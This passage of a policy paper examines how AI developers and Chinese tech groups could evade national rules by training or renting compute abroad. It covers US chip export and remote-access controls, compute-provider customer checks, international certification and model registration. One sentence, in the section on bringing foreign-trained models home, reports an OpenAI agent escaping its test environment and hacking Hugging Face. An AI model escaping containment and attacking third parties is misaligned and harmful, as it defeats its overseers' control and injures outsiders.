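In the third step, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, extended US controls to data centres anywhere that supply a significant amount of compute to Chinese groups. It can bind an owner that had no part in the original sale. Building the chip into a foreign machine doesn't avoid this control, because it has no exemption for products with only a small share of American content.

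Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the destination and on the buyer's corporate group. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. But it exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, if the seller reports the transaction. The rule also restored an older licence requirement for the Gulf states.

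For an Alder data centre with no Chinese customers, the results look like this:

| Site of the data centre | Alder's headquarters stay in the US | Alder moves its headquarters to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence, but the seller must report | Licence needed |
| Abu Dhabi | Licence needed | Licence needed |

The exemption gives Alder a reason to keep its headquarters in the United States but no reason to keep its training there, since the group can fill a data centre in Norway or Malaysia without the US government's permission. The banks chose the same arrangement, keeping the parent at home and the regulated work abroad.

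The United States could instead use its control over chips to regulate AI safety. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) mentions a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to sell the newest American chips only to buyers that agree to minimum safety standards. Such a condition would bind Alder Training in Norway, which a law on training inside the United States would not cover. The present rules aim to keep compute from rivals and include no such condition. The US government therefore has strong leverage over a US developer that moves its training abroad, but has not used it for AI safety.

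### Chinese groups and rented compute

Chinese technology groups are the closest AI parallel to the banks. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and these groups have kept using the chips through companies and data centres in other countries. Like the banks, they left their headquarters and most of their business at home. The main difference is that they are avoiding a foreign government's rules rather than their own government's. Unlike the banks, they also need a physical product that the United States controls.

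A ban only on shipments to China would have been easy to avoid, because a Chinese group could have had a Singapore subsidiary buy the chips. The United States blocked that route by requiring a licence for advanced chips sold anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The CFTC, by contrast, treated a bank's London subsidiary as foreign no matter who owned it.

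The headquarters test applied to the chips' buyer, so Chinese groups could still rent them from someone else. Egan and Heim pointed out this gap in 2023. An October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that rented overseas compute could make up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

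The table shows which arrangements each kind of rule would catch:

| What a Chinese group does | Ban on shipments to China | Headquarters test for buyers | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its Singapore subsidiary buys chips for a data centre in Japan | Not covered | Licence needed | Licence needed above a threshold |
| Its Singapore subsidiary rents the chips from a Japanese company | Not covered | Not covered | Licence needed above a threshold |
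| It lends money to the Japanese company but uses none of the compute | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The threshold in the last column is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Frontier training uses tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller projects. An operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several connected data centres, because the rule adds their compute together. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

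The rule requires a licence to send the chip to the data centre or change its use there, so unlike the June order against Anthropic, it doesn't depend on treating remote use as an export. Data centres that already serve Chinese groups have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat might not deter an operator that will never need another American chip.

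It is disputed whether the earlier renting was arbitrage or evasion. The bureau describes its rule as a logical extension of existing controls, but Morrison Foerster says the rule also contains "contestable" assertions about whether past deals were legal. If the bureau is right about those deals, some companies broke the law while thinking they were using a gap in it.

### What happened when the gap closed

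The rule quickly affected Chinese AI companies. The start-up Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. Another start-up, Moonshot AI, warned that its major releases might take more than a year each instead of six months, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers.

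These companies have an interest in describing the damage in ways that might soften the rule, and none of them knows yet how strictly the US government will enforce it. Still, nothing comparable happened to the banks, whose regulator backed down over its 2013 advisory within twelve days.

For the Chinese groups, the arrangement lasted about four years (T ≈ 4), counting from the first chip controls. They would have had trouble predicting this, since the same administration had earlier approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The November rule was also unusual because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at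 the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

Renting also changed who lost money when the gap closed. A developer that rents can leave the cost of a stranded data centre to its landlord and the landlord's bank. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four loans worth $7.8 billion, for Asian data centres serving Chinese groups, ran into delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. M is therefore much lower for a renter, at least until landlords start charging for the risk.

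A rule against Chinese offshoring may benefit American developers. Data centres across Asia are offering US buyers capacity meant for Chinese customers, according to a compute-trading start-up quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). On the start-up's index, the hourly rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7 percent in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19. This is one company's index over a few weeks, and the price was still far above the $4.55 of a year earlier. But if the trend lasts, the rule will have made it cheaper for Alder to train in Malaysia.

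### Ownership tests and the affiliates rule

Headquarters tests are also weak because a group can move its headquarters, as Manus did when it became a Singapore company. The November rule therefore makes data centres, chip factories and exporters investigate whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. But a licence is mandatory only if the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country, so a group with Chinese founders and a real head office in Singapore might not need one.

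Lending can also give a company influence over a business it doesn't own. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is under investigation over possible transfers of Nvidia chips to China, according to International Business Times' *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia* (2026). Dubitsky (2026) writes in *Nvidia*, citing the Financial Times, that Alibaba's Singapore arm lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its whole business as collateral. The loan doesn't prove that Alibaba used the chips, and it didn't make Alibaba an owner. A test based on who uses the compute would still cover the subsidiary if it supplied enough compute to Alibaba.

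The United States also adopted a broader ownership rule, usually called the affiliates rule. The government keeps lists of individual foreign companies that need a licence for many American products. A listed company could create a subsidiary with a new name and buy through it. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended the rule for a year.

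The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. For now, a listed company's subsidiary can buy many products that its parent can't. It can't freely buy advanced AI chips if the group is headquartered in China, because the headquarters test applies separately.

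If the affiliates rule takes effect, listed companies will have a reason to cut their stakes in subsidiaries to 49 percent. That costs more than removing a guarantee, since the parent gives up half the profit, though it may keep most of the control if the other shareholders are friendly.

### Bills on remote access and chip location

Members of Congress have wanted to go further. Egan and Heim describe a House bill from July 2023 that would have prohibited support for the remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. The pending Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote access, which it could use to order a data centre to cut off a customer even if the operator needed no more chips.

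Another proposal is to check where chips are. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but nobody can make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key.

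Location checks would help against smuggling, because they would reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was in Shenzhen. They would not help with rented compute, because those chips stay where the seller said they would be. To police rentals, a government needs to know who the customer is.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

Egan and Heim propose that companies renting out large amounts of compute be required to verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones, as banks must. They prefer this to a ban on renting to China, partly because a provider can cut off access at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after allowing its export. They also predicted that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose business while China focused on its own technology or found compute elsewhere.

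Cloud companies already hold much of the information they would need. They bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into a number of operations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, would then take about 69 million chip-hours. A cloud company could tell from Alder's bill that Alder might have crossed the threshold, without seeing the model or the training data.

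The bill wouldn't show whether Alder had trained one large model or several small ones. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers could probably distinguish training from ordinary use from basic technical data. Providers can't yet confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. If Alder split its work evenly between two providers, each would see only half the chip-hours, so the providers or the government would have to compare records.

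Many frontier developers own their data centres or have close ties to a cloud company. Heim and colleagues argue that such a developer shouldn't escape the checks by calling its use internal. Otherwise Alder could set up its own cloud subsidiary to carry out the checks, and they would not be very strict.

Under a 2023 executive order, the US government began work on customer checks for foreign users of American clouds, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November rule revives a narrower version, which requires data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, but only to identify Chinese groups, so it poses no risk to an American developer.

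The Chinese groups' move to Southeast Asia lends some support to Heim and colleagues' worry that AI work will migrate to countries without such checks, although the groups went there for chips, not to escape inspections by cloud companies. But a country with lax rules is useful to a developer only if the developer can get chips there, and the United States can make the supply depend on the host's behaviour. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Within days, according to Stan, Malaysia had told 117 approved data centre projects to comply. In that case, the US hold over chips helped get a foreign government to enforce US policy.

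### Old chips, cheaper training and rival suppliers

A government that controls only new supplies of chips has limited power over those already abroad, but those chips quickly lose value to a frontier developer. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. Suppose Alder had 5 percent of the world's AI compute in Norway when the United States cut off its supply of new chips. At that growth rate, those machines would make up about 1.5 percent of the total after one year and less than 0.5 percent after two. Alder could keep using its models, but it would soon fall behind competitors that could still buy chips.

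Falling behind matters less to a developer that only wants to reach a fixed level of ability, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability halved each year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take an eighth as many in three years, or 1.25 × 10²⁵. Controls on chips can therefore delay a dangerous ability without preventing it, and a fixed compute threshold would miss the model trained with less compute. Egan and Heim want governments to review the threshold regularly for this reason.

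*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that spreading training over many small sites can weaken rules that rely on spotting large clusters, although the cost rises sharply for models nearer the frontier.

The supply hook also depends on developers having no good alternative to American-controlled chips. Chinese groups are now turning more to alternatives. ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design, and Alibaba on those of its chip unit, T-Head. Egan and Heim expected a ban on remote access to have a similar effect. If the extra money helps Chinese chipmakers improve, the United States' use of the supply hook will have made it less effective.

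That could take years. China's chipmakers can't meet the demand they already have, AsiaOne reports, and SMIC, the country's leading chip factory, has faced limits on expanding its output. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung, and TSMC has suspended some of their orders for advanced chips. An American developer that wanted to train on Chinese chips would have to compete for them with Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance.

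## Whether one country can close the gap alone

The United States can influence training abroad by withholding chips, but few other governments can. Scholars of financial regulation have long disagreed about what a single country can do when the firms it regulates can move. Some think countries must agree on common rules, while Beylin thinks one country can usually reach its goal alone if it picks the right rule. Others think the possibility that firms will leave is a useful check on bad rules.

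### The case for common rules

Beylin quotes the legal scholar Chris Brummer, who writes that financial institutions can increasingly move to countries with "weaker and potentially suboptimal oversight". A country that tightens its rules alone may lose business without becoming much safer, and the country that gains the business has little reason to tighten its own. If every country had the same rule and enforced it equally, no firm would move to escape it, because C would be zero in the inequality for when moving pays.

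Verdier (2012), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, examines how countries have tried to agree on financial rules, mostly through informal networks of regulators and non-binding standards. He finds mixed results, shaped by history and politics. He still believes that international finance creates problems states "cannot fully address by acting unilaterally", a line Beylin quotes.

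Swaps show how an agreement can fall short, since the G20 countries wrote different rules under their common framework and dealers used the differences.

National interests also affect what countries agree to. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. If a country's leading bank opposed a proposal, the probability that its regulator opposed it too rose by 30 percent. Negotiators from a country with one or two frontier developers might likewise oppose rules that those developers oppose.

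Not every AI rule needs international agreement. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine policy areas, using four reasons for countries to cooperate:

- Harm crosses borders.
- Companies can exploit differences between rules.
- Some governments lack the capacity to regulate.
- National systems need to work together.

They found strong benefits from cooperation on oversight of compute providers, model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and content provenance (tracing where content came from). The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, bias, data privacy and the origins of training data.

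In the American experience, the United States can restrict chips by itself, but customer checks by compute providers work less well if Alder can rent compute in another country.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries that had adopted minimum standards for AI and could enforce them. National regulators would still oversee companies, although a small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

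Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards. If a country's regulator falls short, the agency can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Under one version of the standards, a certified country would require licences for developing and deploying large models, for companies that train them, and for large data centres. The suggested threshold for a model is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's, though Trager and colleagues expected it to change. The licences would cover training, before a model had any customers.

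Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Suppose Alder Training trains a model in an uncertified country. Alder Ireland could no longer sell the model in certified markets, and Alder Training would struggle to buy chips. Putting another subsidiary's name on the model wouldn't help, because the import rule depends on where the training took place.

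A country would normally be tempted to let others enforce the ban on products from uncertified countries while its own companies kept trading. Trager and colleagues would remove that temptation by making enforcement a condition of certification. If Norway let in banned products, it could lose its own certificate, and Norwegian AI companies would then lose their export markets.

International trade law has exceptions for safety and national security that might allow such restrictions, provided that governments don't use them to discriminate arbitrarily or protect their own industries.

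Trager and colleagues point to the record of similar systems. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when countries founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, which targets money laundering, rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022.

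Neither figure is strong evidence about AI. Aircraft also became safer for technical reasons. Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess, so better compliance may not mean less laundering.

The proposal has other weaknesses. A model is harder to stop at a border than a ship, because it can arrive over the internet or help design a product without leaving an obvious trace. Powerful countries also disagree more about AI than about aviation, and some might use inspections to learn their rivals' secrets. Trager and colleagues would reduce that risk by leaving inspections of the leading companies to their own governments. But the Basel votes suggest that a government may go easy on its leading company, and the international organisation would have limited ways to find out.

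The system could also break down if a major market left. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, is the obvious candidate because its government prefers light regulation.

Military AI would remain outside the system. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the countries it covers. If an exclusion is broad, a developer might avoid civilian rules by training a model under a defence contract and later adapting it for sale, unless the rules applied at that point.

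A smaller group of countries could start sooner. Lancieri and colleagues expect any common AI rules to form around clubs of countries with similar interests, and Trager and colleagues think allies would share sensitive information more readily. But a club would leave out the countries most likely to offer lighter rules, so it would depend heavily on its trade restrictions.

### Keeping a subsidiary's losses away from its parent

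Beylin accepts that common rules would help but denies that countries always need them. He argues that without agreement, a country has fewer kinds of rule to choose from but can still pursue the same goal. For example, when dealers avoided the open platforms by trading in London, the United States could still have used antitrust law against them if they overcharged American customers, though this would have been slower and harder than requiring open platforms.

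He applies the same reasoning to the danger that swaps pose to the financial system. US regulators may not need to control what a London subsidiary trades if they can stop its losses from reaching the New York bank. The losses could travel in several ways, and he suggests a barrier for each:

| How the subsidiary's trouble reaches the parent | Possible barrier |
|---|---|
| The parent's shares in it lose value | Count those shares at a discount when measuring the parent's capital |
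| It cannot repay loans or honour trades with the parent | Limit such dealings, as US law already does between banks and their sister companies |
| Its default counts as a default under the parent's own contracts | Ban contract terms that have this effect |
| The parent chooses to rescue it | Cap the money the parent can put in, or ban rescues that would endanger the parent |
| Customers lose faith in the shared brand | Make the subsidiary use a different name |

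Suppose a New York bank has $60 billion in capital, including a $10 billion stake in its London subsidiary. If the subsidiary collapses and the bank loses only its stake, it has $50 billion left. If the regulator did not count the stake as capital, the bank would have to meet its capital requirement with the other $50 billion from the start, so the collapse could not push it below the requirement. If the regulator counted half the stake, the bank would have $55 billion to count toward the requirement and would lose $5 billion of that in the collapse.

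The discount would also make offshore trading less attractive. The bank would have to hold more capital to keep the subsidiary, which would raise V, the yearly cost of the structure.

These barriers might fail during a crisis, when Beylin doubts that regulators would have the discipline to forbid a rescue. The CFTC and SEC would also have to cooperate with several banking regulators, which is difficult in the fragmented American system. And trouble in an offshore market can hurt American firms that never traded there but hold related investments. For these reasons, Beylin thinks similar rules across the world might control systemic risk more efficiently than barriers around each parent.

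### Bringing a foreign-trained model home

An AI law modeled on this remedy would let Alder train a model abroad, but nobody could use that model in the United States until Alder had shown that it met American standards for testing and security.

The law would have to cover more than the weights themselves. Otherwise Alder Training could keep the weights on its own machines abroad and let researchers in California use the model over the internet. Even if the law covered remote use, Alder could use the foreign model to produce training data for a second model in California. Congress would have to decide whether the second model needed approval because it was trained on that data.

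Some standards would also have to apply from the start of training. Testers can examine a finished model for dangerous abilities, but they can't undo an earlier theft of its weights from a badly guarded data centre. Alder would need to keep records that American officials could check, and the host country might not welcome American inspectors.

If the law worked, Alder would save little by training abroad, because it would still have to meet American standards. The law would also cover internal deployment in California, which rules based on customers often miss. Its force would depend on how much Alder wanted to use the model in the United States, which is probably a great deal while its researchers live there.

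But an AI model can harm Americans without anyone bringing it into the country. Beylin observes that financial services flow through contracts between identifiable parties, so their direct effects mostly stay with those parties, whereas wind and currents can carry pollution to people outside the transaction. AI can also harm outsiders. Trager and colleagues note that criminals could release a biological weapon far from where an AI system designed it, or use AI to send deceptive emails to people in any country. When OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the victim had not bought or imported the agent.

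The United States could hold Alder Inc. responsible for the safety of every model its group trains, wherever the group uses it. This rule, based on corporate control, would work as long as the parent stayed American. It would not cover a foreign developer with no American parent, assets or customers. For such a developer, the United States would have to rely on its control over chips or on another government's cooperation.

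### Making access to the market conditional

Section 715 of Dodd-Frank gives US regulators a blunter unilateral power. According to the text published by GovInfo, the CFTC or the SEC may ban companies domiciled in a foreign country from swaps activity in the United States if it finds that the country's regulation of swaps undermines the stability of the US financial system. It must first consult the Treasury secretary.

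This power would have done little to restrain American banks that traded through London. A ban on British companies' activity in the United States would have covered the American banks' London subsidiaries, but those subsidiaries could still have traded with French banks while their New York parents served American customers. British banks such as Barclays would have suffered more, and might have pressed the British government for stricter rules.

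An AI law copied from section 715 would have the same problem. If it banned only developers domiciled in a lax country, Alder Inc. could itself sell the model, because it is a Delaware corporation. A ban on models trained in that country would be harder to avoid. Either ban would also punish careful developers for their government's failings.

Registration is a milder condition, and it applies to each model instead of each country. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, describes a proposal she made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. A developer that wanted to deploy a frontier model in a country would first tell the government, in confidence:

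- how large the model was and how much compute went into it;
- what data the developer had used;
- what tests the developer had run;
- what it knew about the model's abilities and risks.

The model would not have to pass any test. Hadfield argues that governments can't regulate what they can't see, and that private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models.

Businesses that buy access would also have to check that the model was registered, much as employers must check that a job applicant has permission to work. If Alder Ireland sold an unregistered model to an American hospital, the hospital could face a penalty even if American regulators could not penalize Alder Ireland. Thousands of buyers would then help enforce the law against foreign developers. New York's filing system does not require buyers to make this check.

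The government could also suspend a registration if it found a serious danger. If customers' software checked the model's status each time it used the model, a suspension could take effect almost at once. But officials might hesitate to order one because it would cut off hospitals along with everyone else, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable did in June.

Registration is weaker where there is no buyer. Hadfield leaves open whether the check should apply when a business downloads a model and uses it only internally. A suspension in the United States would also not stop someone abroad from using the model against an American target.

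### When the freedom to leave improves the law

Common rules and conditions on entry both make it harder to escape regulation, which is desirable only if the regulation is good. Beylin suspects that some governments call for common rules partly to keep their financial firms from moving abroad.

Economists have an older argument in favour of mobility. In Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, which Beylin cites, people choose the town whose mix of taxes and public services suits them best, so a town that charges too much for poor services loses residents. Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein apply similar reasoning to law, arguing that inefficient legal systems "end up governing fewer and fewer people and transactions". By this logic, if a country made developers wait two years for a licence that added nothing to safety, some would leave, which would give its legislature a reason to reconsider. Under a single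 worldwide rule, developers would have nowhere to go and legislators would have no better system to compare it with.

Competition can favour stricter rules. The legal scholar John Coffee argued that some foreign companies list their shares in the United States because its disclosure and liability rules are stricter. By accepting those rules, a well-run company shows investors that it expects to meet them. Beylin reports that studies of stock listings have generally supported this idea, known as the bonding hypothesis.

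Something similar could happen in AI. Say a strict country's rules would cost a careful developer an extra $100 million a year and a careless one $400 million, because the careless one would have to change more. If customers would pay $250 million more a year for models from that country, the careful developer would gain $150 million a year by moving there, while the careless one would lose $150 million. Customers could then treat being based in the strict country as evidence that a developer is careful. Langdock and Codesphere adopted European parent companies partly to reassure customers, though they were offering independence from American law, not safer models.

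Carruthers and Lamoreaux found that businesses have seldom fled stricter rules. This weakens the case for common rules, because a country that acts alone may lose less than its government fears. But it also weakens Tiebout's argument, because a legislature is under little pressure to improve bad rules if few firms leave over them.

A more serious objection is that the people an AI model harms may live outside the country its developer chose. Tiebout's model assumed that one town's services neither helped nor harmed its neighbours. Suppose Alder Training brings its host country $200 million a year in taxes and wages, and its models cause an average of $1 billion a year in harm worldwide, 2 percent of it in the host country. The host gains a net $180 million a year by keeping its rules lax, while people elsewhere lose $980 million. Those people can't vote in the host country, and Alder has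 no reason to consider them when it decides where to locate.

Bonding doesn't solve this problem either, because a hospital can pay extra for a safe model but has no say in which model criminals use to attack it.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose to keep some competition without letting developers choose the level of safety. The government would set the required outcome, for example that a model must not help terrorists build a biological weapon more easily than they could with existing tools. Licensed private regulators would compete to supply the tests and technical rules, and each developer would choose a regulator. Developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient one, so the government would have to keep checking that every regulator achieved the required outcome. A government could do this alone, but only for developers already subject to its law.

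### Evidence that would help decide

Developers moving their training abroad would not by itself show that countries need common rules. In the swaps market, dealers moved, but American customers kept most of their protections. The case for common rules would be much stronger if a large country set conditions on entry to its market, training moved to laxer countries anyway, and models trained there then harmed people in the large country.

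Beylin's view would gain support if developers trained abroad but still met the conditions, and if their models caused no more harm in the regulating country than models trained there. The case for competition would need evidence that developers were choosing stricter countries to win customers, or that harm did not increase when a country relaxed a rule after developers left. Researchers would have to count victims in every country, because a lax country could look safe while its developers' models harmed people abroad.

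Before introducing new rules, AI regulators could record where large training runs take place, which would give them the kind of earlier figures that Beylin's swaps study lacked. Incident reports would also need to state where the developer trained the model and where the victims were.

Even with good records, governments would learn little about how well their rules prevent rare disasters. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year under lax rules and a 1 percent chance under strict ones. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be about 90 percent under the lax rules and about 95 percent under the strict ones. Because five quiet years would be almost equally likely under either set of rules, governments would have to choose between them largely on evidence from smaller incidents and tests.
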